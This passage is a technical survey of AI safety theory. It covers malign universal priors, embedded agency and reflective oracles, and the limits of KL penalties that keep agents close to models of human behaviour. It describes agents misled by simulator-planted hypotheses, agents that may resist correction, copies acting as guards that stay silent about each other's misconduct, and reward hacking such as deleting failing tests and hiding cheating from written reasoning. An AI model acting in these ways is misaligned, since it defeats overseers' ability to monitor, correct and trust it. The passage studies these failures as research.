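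An honest program also has to be economical. Someone who receives ten million bits per second for 80 years collects about $2.5 \times 10^{16}$ bits. The Earth contains roughly $10^{51}$ electrons, so a program that listed their states would be far longer than the data it was supposed to explain. It is much cheaper to simulate the whole universe from simple laws and then specify where in it to find the data. The lengths to compare are therefore

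$$\text{honest} = \text{our laws} + \text{location of the data}$$

$$\text{malign} = \text{their laws} + \text{reading rule} + \log_2\frac{1}{p_{\text{try}}} + \log_2\frac{1}{p_{\text{target}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{try}}$ is the probability that the inhabitants try to influence the prior, and $p_{\text{target}}$ is the share of their effort that goes into reproducing our data. A 1% chance of trying adds only about 7 bits.

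Specifying the location may take many bits, because a camera that guides an important decision is no easier to find than any other object on Earth. The inhabitants can ignore data that nobody uses for important decisions. They can also concentrate on users whose universal machine gives the inhabitants' universe a short description. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion users have such a machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By these estimates, narrowing the targets in both ways shortens the malign program by 30 to 40 bits, and a 40-bit reduction multiplies its weight by about a trillion.

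Cohen objects in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* (2021) that an honest program could take the same shortcut. It could search simulated universes for data that matter to users of the prior and print what it finds, without relying on any inhabitants. Both kinds of program would then need the same number of bits to pick our data out of the important data, so this step favours neither. In a discussion with Christiano below the post, Cohen guesses how many bits the remaining steps would take.

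| What the program has to specify | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Malign: intelligent life appears | 18 | 10–50 |
| Malign: the output starts late enough for the inhabitants to control it | 18 | 10–30 |
| Malign: they guess correctly how the program reads their universe | 40 | 18–150 |
| Malign: they decide to reproduce important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| Malign: they decide to mislead the user later | 5 | 1–12 |
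| Honest: search directly for important data | 30 | 18–100 |

The malign steps add up to 96 bits, so on these guesses the honest program is 66 bits shorter and has almost $10^{20}$ times the weight. But the low ends of the malign ranges add up to only 47 bits, and the honest search might take 100 bits. Cohen also lowered his guess for the third row to 25 bits during the discussion.

Christiano thinks a malign program could skip most of the first three rows by searching many universes for a pattern that inhabitants might create as a signal. He expects this search to be easier to specify than a search for important data. Cohen's preliminary guess is that the description lengths of the two searches are within 8 to 15 bits of each other. A 15-bit difference changes the relative weight by a factor of about 30,000, and nobody knows how to measure these lengths well enough to settle which search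 is easier to specify.

### Could the inhabitants do it, and would they?

Cohen also doubts that the inhabitants could control the output. The program's output has no effect on the universe it simulates, so the inhabitants can't observe it. For every program that converts some signal into a 1, another of equal length converts the same signal into a 0.

Christiano replies that the inhabitants can guess, and can try many signals at once, such as bursts of high-energy light or patterns of star-sized clumps of matter. Programs that read the signals wrongly print nonsense and lose their weight as soon as they are tested against real data, while those that happen to read them correctly keep theirs. The ambiguity between 0 and 1 adds one bit to malign and honest programs alike. This seems to answer the objection, because the user's data pick out the programs in which the inhabitants guessed correctly.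 Guessing still carries a penalty, which is the third row of the table.

Their motives are harder to assess. Predicting what people in other universes will do might take an enormous amount of computation, which the inhabitants could instead use for things they value directly. They would never find out whether they had succeeded, and civilisations with opposite aims might cancel out each other's efforts. Xu suggests that such civilisations could each try with a small probability, or coordinate.

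Malign programs might dominate the prior even if the inhabitants are unlikely to try to mislead the agent. Suppose malign programs would outweigh honest ones by 1,000 to 1 if the inhabitants were certain to try. Christiano calculates that if the probability of trying is one half, malign programs still have 99.8% of the weight. If it were 1%, they would have about 91%.

But the universal prior is incomputable, so a real system could at most reason about what the prior contains. The inhabitants would therefore have to care about influencing someone who only reasons about them and never runs the simulation they live in. Christiano accepts that the argument fails if no civilisation thinks this way. Xu adds that nobody has a reason to manipulate the prior if everyone distrusts it and refuses to use it.

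### Does enough data remove them?

A reviewer of Xu's post concludes from the loss bound that malign programs must lose their influence once the predictor has enough data.

However, data reduce a program's weight only if the program predicts worse than its rivals. Suppose malign programs start with 1,000 times the weight of honest ones, and both predict perfectly for a million rounds. The ratio is still 1,000 to 1. An operator then asks whether it is safe to open a valve. The malign programs predict that it is and the honest ones predict an explosion, so the mixture gives an explosion a probability of about 0.1%. If the operator opens the valve, the explosion eliminates the malign programs, and the mixture loses about ten bits. The loss bound allows this because it limits the total loss but not the harm a single error can do.

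Another commenter points out that malign programs could avoid even this penalty by making false predictions only when the predictor will never learn the right answer. An agent is more vulnerable than a pure predictor because, as with a dogmatic prior, it may never test a false prediction of disaster. More data is therefore a good defence only when feedback always arrives and every error is tolerable, as when a program predicts the next frame of a video.

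### Would a speed penalty help?

It takes a very long time to simulate a universe until a civilisation appears and studies other universes. Under the Speed Prior, a program that runs $2^{200}$ times longer than another receives a penalty of 200 bits. The prior would also penalise a program that simulates our universe from the beginning without misleading the agent. It would probably favour faster approximations that contain no civilisations.

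Fast programs may be malign in another way. Xu describes an argument by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, about a program that classifies images by searching for a suitable neural network and then running it. Searching for the fastest network could take more time than it saves, so the speed penalty may favour a program that uses a slower one. The slower network may do unnecessary computation, which could serve an aim other than classifying images.

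A predictor may also be influenced by simulators without simulating them, if it can reason well enough about what they would do. Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) describes a hypothetical simple universe, Adversaria, that runs a huge number of simulations. An agent that takes this hypothesis seriously may conclude that it is probably in one of these simulations, and then has to consider that the simulators might pause it at a pivotal moment and change what happens next. Matolcsi's *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) likewise holds that Solomonoff induction isn't essential to the problem.

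The simulators have a reason to do this only if the agent would respond. But a commenter on Wyeth's post points out that an agent that decides its beliefs are meant to mislead it can't then act independently of them, since that decision is itself based on a belief. A speed penalty would probably remove the programs in Christiano's argument, but the remaining ones could still mislead the agent.

### Can AIXI be misaligned on the inside?

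Hubinger's example resembles inner misalignment, in which training for one objective produces a system that pursues another. Solomonoff induction gives weight to programs that predict well, and training keeps networks that score well. Such a program or network may contain a reasoner that performs well because doing so serves its own goals.

Researchers disagree about whether AIXI can represent this problem. A critic objected in 2026 that it can't, because the theory assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal its designers specify. Wyeth replied that AIXI still has to learn how its reward arises, and that a malign hypothesis with too much weight could give it a persistent false belief about this. AIXI would still maximise expected reward, but it could behave much like a trained system that had learned the wrong goal. Cohen added that researchers first thought of inner misalignment within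 the AIXI framework, although he doesn't think it is likely to be a problem for highly advanced agents.

The resemblance is only partial, because AIXI can have misleading beliefs about reward but can't acquire a new goal. Suppose a malign program predicts that pressing a red button will bring a large reward. AIXI presses it, receives nothing and drops the program. A trained policy that had come to value pressing the button for its own sake would keep pressing it. AIXI's error would last only if the program's predictions also discouraged it from collecting the evidence against them, as a dogmatic prior does.

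### Acting only when the leading hypotheses agree

One proposed remedy doesn't require the agent to identify which hypotheses are malign. The agent considers every hypothesis whose weight exceeds some threshold and acts only if they all make nearly the same prediction. Otherwise, it stops and asks a person. In the valve example, the honest programs have about 0.1% of the weight, so with a threshold of one in a billion the agent would consider them and ask before anyone opened the valve. A correct answer would eliminate the malign programs without an explosion. An imitation learner can use the same rule, asking the person it imitates when the predictions of its leading models differ.

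The threshold is difficult to choose. As many as a billion hypotheses could each have a weight of at least one in a billion, and an agent that stops whenever any of them disagrees may never act. A higher threshold reduces the number of questions but is more likely to exclude the honest hypothesis. If every hypothesis above the threshold is malign, their agreement gives the agent no reason to trust their predictions.

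A commenter on Xu's post estimates that an honest hypothesis has to be within about 30 bits of the malign ones for such thresholds to work. By Cohen's best guesses, the honest hypothesis is well ahead. But if the 30 to 40 bits that Xu attributes to the simulators' choice of targets became a net advantage for the malign hypotheses, the honest hypothesis would probably fall below the threshold. Xu mentions that choosing the universal machine at random, using detailed historical data, might remove the part of this advantage that comes from knowing the machine. That would work only if the simulators couldn't reconstruct the history or coordinate with one another.

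The reviewer who thinks that capable predictors could reason about simulators would rather change what the hypotheses describe. Each of AIXI's programs must predict the agent's own percepts, so a benign program needs extra code to specify where in the world those percepts come from. If hypotheses described only the world's physical laws, malign ones would lose most of their advantage and a threshold might become practical. The commenter who gave the 30-bit figure doubts that this change would be enough by itself.

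## What changes when the agent is part of the world it models?

All of AIXI's hypotheses describe a world outside the agent. That world receives actions and returns percepts, but it never contains the calculation that picks the actions. A real agent runs on hardware that is part of the world and can be heated, copied or smashed. AIXI can't fix this by adding itself to its hypotheses, because they are all computable and its own policy is not.

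The standard example is an anvil hanging over the agent's computer. A person in the agent's place would expect its fall to end their thinking. AIXI has no hypothesis in which its thinking happens inside that computer, so critics conclude that it has no reason to get out of the way.

The objection combines three problems. AIXI can't model itself. It can't model another agent as capable as itself, such as a second AIXI. And it can't represent a change in how it will choose, although an accident, a virus or a programmer could cause one in a real machine. Solving one may not solve the others.

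### What AIXI can learn about anvils

AIXI can represent the loss of its rewards, either as an endless run of zeros or as the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpret as death. Suppose AIXI controls a robot, and small objects have fallen on the robot's computer twenty times, each stopping AIXI's reward for one second per kilogram. A short program reproduces this record and predicts that a 100-kilogram anvil will stop the reward for 100 seconds. A program that makes an exception for anvils has to be longer, so AIXI gives it less weight. AIXI would therefore probably move out of the anvil's way, even though it has no idea that it is the computer.

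An AIXI agent with some experience of minor damage may learn not to drop an anvil on itself. This isn't guaranteed, because AIXI's predictions are certain to become accurate only for the actions it takes. But people also avoid anvils without having tested one on themselves, so the anvil objection is weaker than it first appears, at least for such an agent.

### A grain of truth

A Bayesian learner has a grain of truth if its prior gives some weight to what is really happening. When several learners interact, each one's world contains the others, so each has to give some weight to the others' actual policies. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if players meet this condition in an endlessly repeated game whose rules they know, they come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing policy alone.

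*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the prisoner's dilemma to show why the condition is hard to meet. Suppose two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player believes the other follows some "grim" policy, which cooperates until a fixed date or until the opponent defects, and then defects for ever. Once anyone has defected, all these policies defect for ever, so the best reply is to do the same. Before that, a player only has to decide how long to keep cooperating. The best reply is therefore also a grim policy, and both players have a grain of truth.

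If the list also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, a player may want to cooperate once after a defection to find out whether the opponent will make peace. No policy on the list does this, so the list no longer contains the best reply. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains why adding that reply doesn't solve the problem. Adding one player's best policy to the other's hypotheses changes the other player's beliefs. The other player's best policy may then change too, and the first player's hypotheses may not include the new one. A solution needs a class of policies that already contains the best replies to mixtures over that class.

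### Reflective oracles

The class of computable policies is too small, because the best reply to a universal mixture over it is not computable. Leike and his co-authors needed a larger class that contains the best reply to a universal mixture over its own members.

The 2016 solution lets every program toss coins and use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including those that use the oracle themselves. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, prints 1 with a probability above a given number $p$. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability of a 1 is above $p$, and "no" if the probability of a 0 is above $1-p$. Otherwise it may give either answer, or choose at random.

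The random answers prevent contradictions. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether the program will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle says "yes" with probability $q$, the program prints 1 with probability $1-q$. If $q$ were below 1/2, this probability would be above 1/2, so the oracle would have to say "yes" every time and $q$ would be 1. If $q$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to say "no" every time and $q$ would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so $q$ must be 1/2.

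The rest of the construction has four steps:

1. The oracle fills in missing probability. Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.5, prints 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs for ever. The oracle says "yes" for every $p$ below 0.5 and "no" for every $p$ above 0.7. The point where its answers switch becomes the probability of a 1, and the remainder becomes the probability of a 0.
2. A program with access to the oracle can compute the Bayes mixture over all such programs, so the mixture is itself one of the hypotheses.
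3. Such a program can also choose the best action. If two actions have values $V_1$ and $V_2$ between 0 and 1, the agent asks about a program that prints 1 with probability $(V_1 - V_2 + 1)/2$. For values of 0.6 and 0.5 this is 0.55, so the oracle must confirm that it exceeds 1/2, and the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm.
4. A computable game that contains several of these agents is therefore also among the hypotheses, and each agent gives it some weight.

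No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit computable. Their procedure lists all possible questions to the oracle. At stage $k$ it tries answers to the first $k$ questions, runs the programs for $k$ steps and checks for contradictions. If it can't extend a set of answers to the next stage, it backtracks. Each stage has only finitely many sets of answers to try, so the answers eventually settle, although nobody can tell when. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, therefore has an algorithm that one can stop at any time for a provisional answer. Nobody has proved that AIXI itself has such an algorithm without allowing a margin of error.

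### When such agents meet

A grain of truth isn't enough if the agents don't know what game they are playing. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second if they differ. Suppose the first player keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while the second always shows heads. The first wins two-thirds of the rounds, but could win all of them by always showing heads. The second could win every round by showing the opposite of the first player's pattern. Leike and colleagues show that dogmatic priors can keep both players playing this way for ever, because each believes any deviation will end all reward.

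Thompson sampling avoids this because it keeps exploring. If all the agents use it in a computable game, each agent's policy is within any chosen margin of the best reply with probability approaching 1. This guarantee covers only situations that actually arise, and the outcome can still be bad, since permanent defection is a Nash equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor, corrects and extends the 2016 paper. The earlier paper concentrated on unknown games and did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and maximise expected reward. The new paper supplies the proof and extends the oracle from two possible outputs to any finite number. It also constructs a version of Self-AIXI whose beliefs about its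 own policy include the policy it follows. All of the results are limit computable.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Reflective AIXI can model other agents as capable as itself, but it still treats its own policy as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this separation. Its agents use a Bayes mixture over "universes", each of which generates the whole history, including the agent's own actions. The agent therefore updates its beliefs when it acts as well as when it receives a percept.

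The game with the prize and the frog showed how treating one's own actions as evidence can mislead an agent. But an action can be real evidence about other agents that run similar programs, such as AI systems built from the same base model. Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs above, against a copy of itself. If it treats the copy's choice as independent and thinks the copy will cooperate with probability $c$, cooperating is worth $2c$ and defecting is worth $1 + 2c$, so it defects. If it instead expects the copy to match its own choice with probability $s$, the values are

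$$\text{cooperate: } 2s \qquad\qquad \text{defect: } s + 3(1-s) = 3 - 2s$$

It therefore cooperates if $s$ is above 3/4. With an exact copy, $s$ is 1, and each player gets 2 instead of 1.

The universal prior encourages this kind of reasoning. Two copies of a 1,000-bit policy take only slightly more than 1,000 bits to describe, while two unrelated policies of that length take about 2,000. The paper proves that under a universal prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. Averaged over the prior, an agent that uses this information predicts at least as well as one that ignores it, though it may do worse in a particular universe.

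Under the main convergence theorem, an agent's predictions of both its actions and its percepts converge to the truth if its mixture gives some weight to the universe that contains that agent. In repeated games, such agents converge to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one according to its own beliefs and its experience closely matches those beliefs. The paper also proves that a suitable predictor exists, as an alternative to reflective oracles.

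None of this guarantees that copies will cooperate. An agent that always defects never learns what would have happened if it had cooperated, so it may keep believing that its copy would have defected anyway. Ruling out such errors requires further conditions.

An agent that predicts its actions and percepts together can also fail when its own policy is not among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter's variant of AIXI had this weakness, but they prove that a simple change partly fixes it. If the predictor rescales its probabilities at each step so that they sum to one, it learns any deterministic computable world, even if an adversary picks the actions. Whether this extends to worlds with randomness is an open problem.

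### When the world changes the agent

AIXI can learn that a blow may break its robot's arm, because a program can predict that the command "press right" will no longer have any effect, but it can't learn that a blow may change which commands it gives.

Suppose a robot has ten rounds left. In the first, it chooses between a shortcut that pays 1 and a harmless detour that pays nothing. In each of the other nine, it presses one of two buttons, one of which pays 1 and the other nothing. The shortcut passes a strong magnet that will scramble the robot's controller and make it press buttons at random from then on. The shortcut is therefore worth $1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$, and the detour is worth 9. But AIXI assumes that it will always press the better button, so it values the shortcut at 10 and takes it. Past accidents wouldn't correct this error, because AIXI's mixture takes actions as given, so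 random presses in its history don't change what it assumes about its future choices.

A self-model helps only if the agent uses it to plan. One design in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* ignores its self-model and searches for the best policy, as AIXI does, so it would make the same mistake. Another plans a limited number of steps ahead and assumes that after those steps it will behave as its self-model predicts. If this agent plans one step ahead and has learned what magnets do to controllers, it will value the shortcut at 5.5 and take the detour.

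*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines a measure of intelligence for agents that their environment computes, can modify, and limits in time and space. In the most extreme version, the agent is just a collection of bits in the environment's memory. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence.

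Lewandowski and colleagues add more structure by assuming that each part of the world depends directly only on its neighbours, as in the Game of Life. An agent is then a finite region of the world, and its percepts and actions cross the region's boundary. The world always has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent is. The agent's goal is to behave in ways that are complex but predictable from its experience, and it does worse if it ever stops learning. In their experiments, deep nonlinear networks struggled to sustain this behaviour, while deep linear networks did better as they grew.

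### Repair or replacement

In the essay series *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth is optimistic that such problems can be repaired within the theory. Reflective oracles support that optimism, at least for modelling other agents. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge the serious limitation that reflective AIXI still has unlimited computation. An agent that can already compute everything it needs gains nothing from a faster processor, so the theory doesn't show how a real agent would try to improve itself.

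Other researchers want to start from different foundations. Soares's *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* separates the problem of inferring a universe that contains and computes the agent from the problem of achieving goals inside it. AIXI's hypotheses only have to reproduce its percepts, but Soares's agent must also work out how it fits into the universe. Soares and Benya Fallenstein made such problems part of a wider research agenda at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Fallenstein also helped invent reflective oracles, so the two camps overlap. A commenter on the post *Embedded World-Models* expects a proper treatment of embeddedness to make theories of AIXI's type irrelevant or useless.

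Infra-Bayesianism, a framework by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, drops the requirement that one of the agent's hypotheses be exactly true. The podcast AXRP (2021) introduces it as a response both to worlds too complex for the agent to describe exactly and to worlds that can simulate what the agent will do. Each hypothesis is, roughly, a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its worst result within that set.

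For example, suppose the left button gives a reward of 0.5 and the right one gives between 0.3 and 0.9 on average, depending on an opponent too complicated to model. A Bayesian agent that expects 0.6 from the right button will press it. An infra-Bayesian agent presses the left one, because the worst case on the right is 0.3. If the right button would in fact have averaged 0.9, the infra-Bayesian agent gets 0.4 less reward per round than it could have. But it needs only a true partial description of its opponent, which is much easier to find than a complete one.

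Infra-Bayesian physicalism extends the framework to agents inside their world. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy discusses how it bears on malign priors and on bridge rules, which connect a description of the world to the agent's percepts. The two topics are related because malign programs get part of their advantage from an honest program's need to specify where its percepts come from.

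### Which safety conclusions depend on this

The argument about reward tampering doesn't depend on embeddedness. The camera and the reward button are outside the agent whether or not it is embedded, so AIXI can represent what happens when it interferes with them. The results about traps and exploration don't depend on embeddedness either.

Conclusions about self-protection change when the agent is part of the world it models. AIXI would take the shortcut past the magnet, and it resembles the "ignorant" agent that may change its own goal by accident. An agent that plans with an accurate self-model is closer to the "realistic" agent, which keeps its goal and may resist designers who try to correct it. AIXI's failure to protect its own workings is therefore no reason to expect the same of a system that knows it runs on a computer. We also can't rely on embeddedness to prevent self-improvement,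 since a system that models itself badly might still be able to design a successor without this weakness.

The same reasoning affects proposals to have AI systems guard one another. Suppose two copies of an agent guard each other, and each can report the other's misconduct or stay silent, with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above. A guard will report if it treats the other's choice as independent of its own, but it will stay silent if it expects its copy to make the same choice, even if the two can't communicate. Guards built from different models might assign a lower probability to a match, and if that probability fell below 3/4, reporting would again be the better choice.

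## Does staying close to a model of human behaviour keep the agent safe?

Designers who don't know how to write a goal that is safe to maximise can instead limit how far an agent departs from what people do. They first train a predictor of human behaviour, such as a language model that learns to continue human text. They then train an agent to maximise reward, with a penalty for behaving differently from the predictor. They hope that if people would never do something disastrous, the agent won't either.

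Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, describe reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as a widely used way to fine-tune language models with human feedback. A separate model learns to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, and its scores serve as the reward.

### What the penalty measures

The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For an agent with policy $\pi$ and a predictor $\rho$, it is

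$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log_2\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$$

This is the average evidence, in bits, that the agent's behaviour gives an observer that the agent and not the predictor is acting.

Suppose a coding assistant can either repair a faulty program or delete the test that the program fails, and the predictor gives deletion a probability of 1/1,024. An assistant that always deletes the test has a divergence of 10 bits from the predictor, and one that deletes it half the time has a divergence of about 4. If the predictor gave deletion a probability of zero, any chance of deletion would make the divergence infinite.

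The agent maximises its expected reward minus $\lambda$ times the divergence, where $\lambda$ is the price of one bit. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy takes the predictor's probability for each output $x$ and multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward $r(x)$. With the divergence in bits, the policy is

$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(x)\,2^{\,r(x)/\lambda}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. If deleting the test brings a reward of 1 and repairing the program brings 0, a price of 0.2 per bit keeps the probability of deletion at about 3%. At a price of 0.1 it is about 50%, and at 0.05 it is 99.9%.

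Without a penalty, the agent would produce only the outputs with the highest reward. A language model would then repeat a few texts, even if the reward were a perfect measure of what people want. The penalty preserves variety, but it still allows any behaviour to which the predictor gives a nonzero probability, as long as the reward outweighs the penalty.

### An imitation is not the person

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where the predictor is a Bayesian imitator, which learns from a limited record of a trusted person's actions. Its Proposition 1 is that an agent can be very close to a good imitation of the person and still be infinitely far from the person.

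Suppose a person never deletes tests, but the imitator has too little data to rule out deletion and gives it a probability of 1%. The person's divergence from the imitator is only 0.015 bits, so the imitation is good by the usual standard. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but deletes about one test in a hundred. Because the person never does this, the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

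The difference arises because training makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{imitator})$ small. This measure heavily penalises an imitator that gives a low probability to something the person does, but only slightly penalises one that gives some probability to things the person would never do. To be safe, the agent needs a small $\mathrm{KL}(\text{agent}\,\|\,\text{person})$, which nobody can calculate without knowing the person's policy.

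### Thirty bits for a lifetime

A 1% error rate may be tolerable, but an agent that maximises reward will look for the imitator's errors that yield the most reward. Theorem 1 of the same paper shows how little the agent can need to diverge from the imitator to exploit these errors when the imitator uses Solomonoff induction.

We can modify any hypothesis about the person by adding the clause "after event $E$, do whatever maximises reward", where $E$ is something that has never happened before, such as the first time an action would send an email to the White House. The original and modified hypotheses make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no earlier data can change their relative weights. If the clause takes 30 bits of code, the modified hypothesis has at least $2^{-30}$ of the original's weight. Because we can modify every hypothesis this way, the modified ones together have at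 least about a billionth of the total weight.

The imitator therefore gives any course of action after $E$ at least a billionth of the probability that a reward maximiser would give it. It follows that the maximiser's divergence from the imitator, over the whole of its remaining life, is at most 30 bits. The general bound, in bits, is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\le K(U)+K(E)+K(s)+d$$

where $\xi$ is the imitator, $U$ is the goal, $s$ is a number that tells the search for a good policy when to stop, and $d$ is a small constant. The person's actual character doesn't appear in the bound.

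A lifetime of strange behaviour uses so few bits because the imitator learns from the agent's actions. Suppose every unmodified hypothesis gives each of the maximiser's actions a probability of 1/2. After 30 such actions, the agent has used 29 bits, and the imitator assigns probability 1/2 to the clause having taken effect. All the agent's later actions together, even if there are millions, use one more bit.

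A goal such as "add up the rewards" has a very short program, but $s$ may not. It depends on the probability of the entire history so far, and if that probability is $2^{-10^{12}}$, specifying its size could take about 40 bits. The total for an experienced agent could therefore be well above 30 bits, but even 100 bits is very little over a lifetime. Cohen and colleagues note that one can choose a target for the search that makes $s$ simpler, possibly by giving up some reward.

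A penalty for each bit of divergence from the model of human behaviour doesn't prevent the switch if the agent lives long enough. If each bit subtracts one unit of reward and switching brings an extra 0.5 per round, the agent recovers the penalty for a 30-bit switch after 60 rounds. A strict limit on divergence works better, but it has to be tight. With a limit of 3 bits, the agent can still switch with a probability of 10% and imitate otherwise, because this policy diverges by at most 3 bits.

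The theorem shows that the agent can get near-maximal reward within a modest budget, but not that the resulting behaviour is harmful. The behaviour is dangerous if the surest way to get that much reward is to seize control of the reward itself. The theorem only requires the modified hypotheses to be simple, whereas Christiano's argument about the universal prior needs hypotheses that contain intelligent beings.

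The danger comes from combining the imitator with an optimiser. An imitator acting alone would follow the clause about one time in a billion. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) argues that even very advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and replies to six arguments to the contrary, including one Christiano made in 2016.

Limiting the total variation distance works even worse than limiting the KL divergence. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. If the limit is 1%, the agent may have a 1% chance of doing something the person would never do, even when the imitation is perfect. A finite KL divergence at least rules out anything to which the imitator gives zero probability. Cohen and colleagues prove that the only actions that become more likely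 under a total variation limit are those that maximise reward.

### Why more data hardly helps

More data makes the imitator more accurate, but it also leaves fewer simple events that could serve as $E$. Once an event has happened, it can't serve as $E$, because the imitator's data includes what the person did next. However, by Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

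For example, after a million rounds, the agent can soon use "round $2^{20}$" as its event, and after a trillion rounds it can use "round $2^{40}$". The program needs to store only the exponent, which takes 5 bits for 20 and 6 bits for 40, so with a million times more data, specifying the switch takes only about one more bit. While it waits, the agent can imitate the person perfectly, which uses none of its budget.

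A date is an artificial trigger, but simple new events also keep happening in ordinary life. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model then close to the state of the art. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each of the student's replies, another model scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. A conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Mixtral was also the predictor that the agent had to stay close to.

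They first tried a fixed penalty for divergence, as companies do. The penalty stopped working once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a larger one kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore strictly limited the agent's divergence to 10 or 20 nats per conversation (about 14 or 29 bits).

The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty line from the teacher usually led to an empty reply from the student, which scored a neutral 0.5 and left room for many more replies. The first few silences used up most of the divergence from Mixtral that the agents were allowed. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. The 10-nat limit was too small to allow this switch, and the agent was silent less consistently.

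GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, compared pairs of conversations. It usually preferred teachers that had undergone less optimisation.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral over the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral over the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent over the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that Mixtral would do in only one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from Mixtral, as Proposition 1 allows. Their doubt is a judgement about the training data rather than a measurement.

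They then doubled the length of the conversations without changing the budget, which halved the average divergence per token. The 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. A low divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that an agent is behaving normally.

The experiment shows that a trained agent can find a simple behaviour to which its predictor assigns a low probability, and then continue it with little penalty. It doesn't test the whole theorem, because Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian reasoner and the agent didn't wait for an unprecedented event. It also doesn't confirm that near-optimal policies are simple, because silence is a simple policy for reasons other than maximising reward. The evidence comes from one task and six training runs, after Cohen and colleagues discarded a seventh in which the agent had learned to collect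 much less reward.

### Penalties in more recent training

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all leading language models used a penalty of this kind, but it is no longer clear that they all do. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions researchers who advise dropping the penalty because it is too conservative for long chains of reasoning, and *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets it to zero. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute, most leading open training methods, such as those of DeepSeek and Kimi, include such a penalty, but the developers of closed models don't publish this information.

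The penalty has some effect. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) links smaller penalties to more reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. But *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a penalty limits the size of the policy's change, not its direction. A hack is sure to stay unlikely only if it was also unlikely under the original model.

An agent can also depart from the model of human behaviour with little penalty when nothing unprecedented has happened. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers a language model that earns reward when its answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. The language model can get full reward by always giving the same answer. The penalty for departing adds up token by token, so changing only the final answer incurs a much smaller penalty than changing the reasoning that leads to it.

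Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four open models on hard programming problems whose tests the models could cheat. They trained each model with no KL penalty and with two different KL penalties. The prompt described the ways to cheat and told the models not to use them. All four models learned to cheat in most of these three settings. A follow-up in June 2026 found that models trained with a penalty still cheated but were less likely to mention it in their written reasoning. These results show that a moderate penalty can fail, but they are only indirect evidence for Theorem 1, because the prompt told the models how to cheat.

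A much stronger penalty would also hinder harmless learning. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) found that KL penalties made it considerably harder for a model to learn harmless tasks that differed from what it already did.

### An imitator that asks for help

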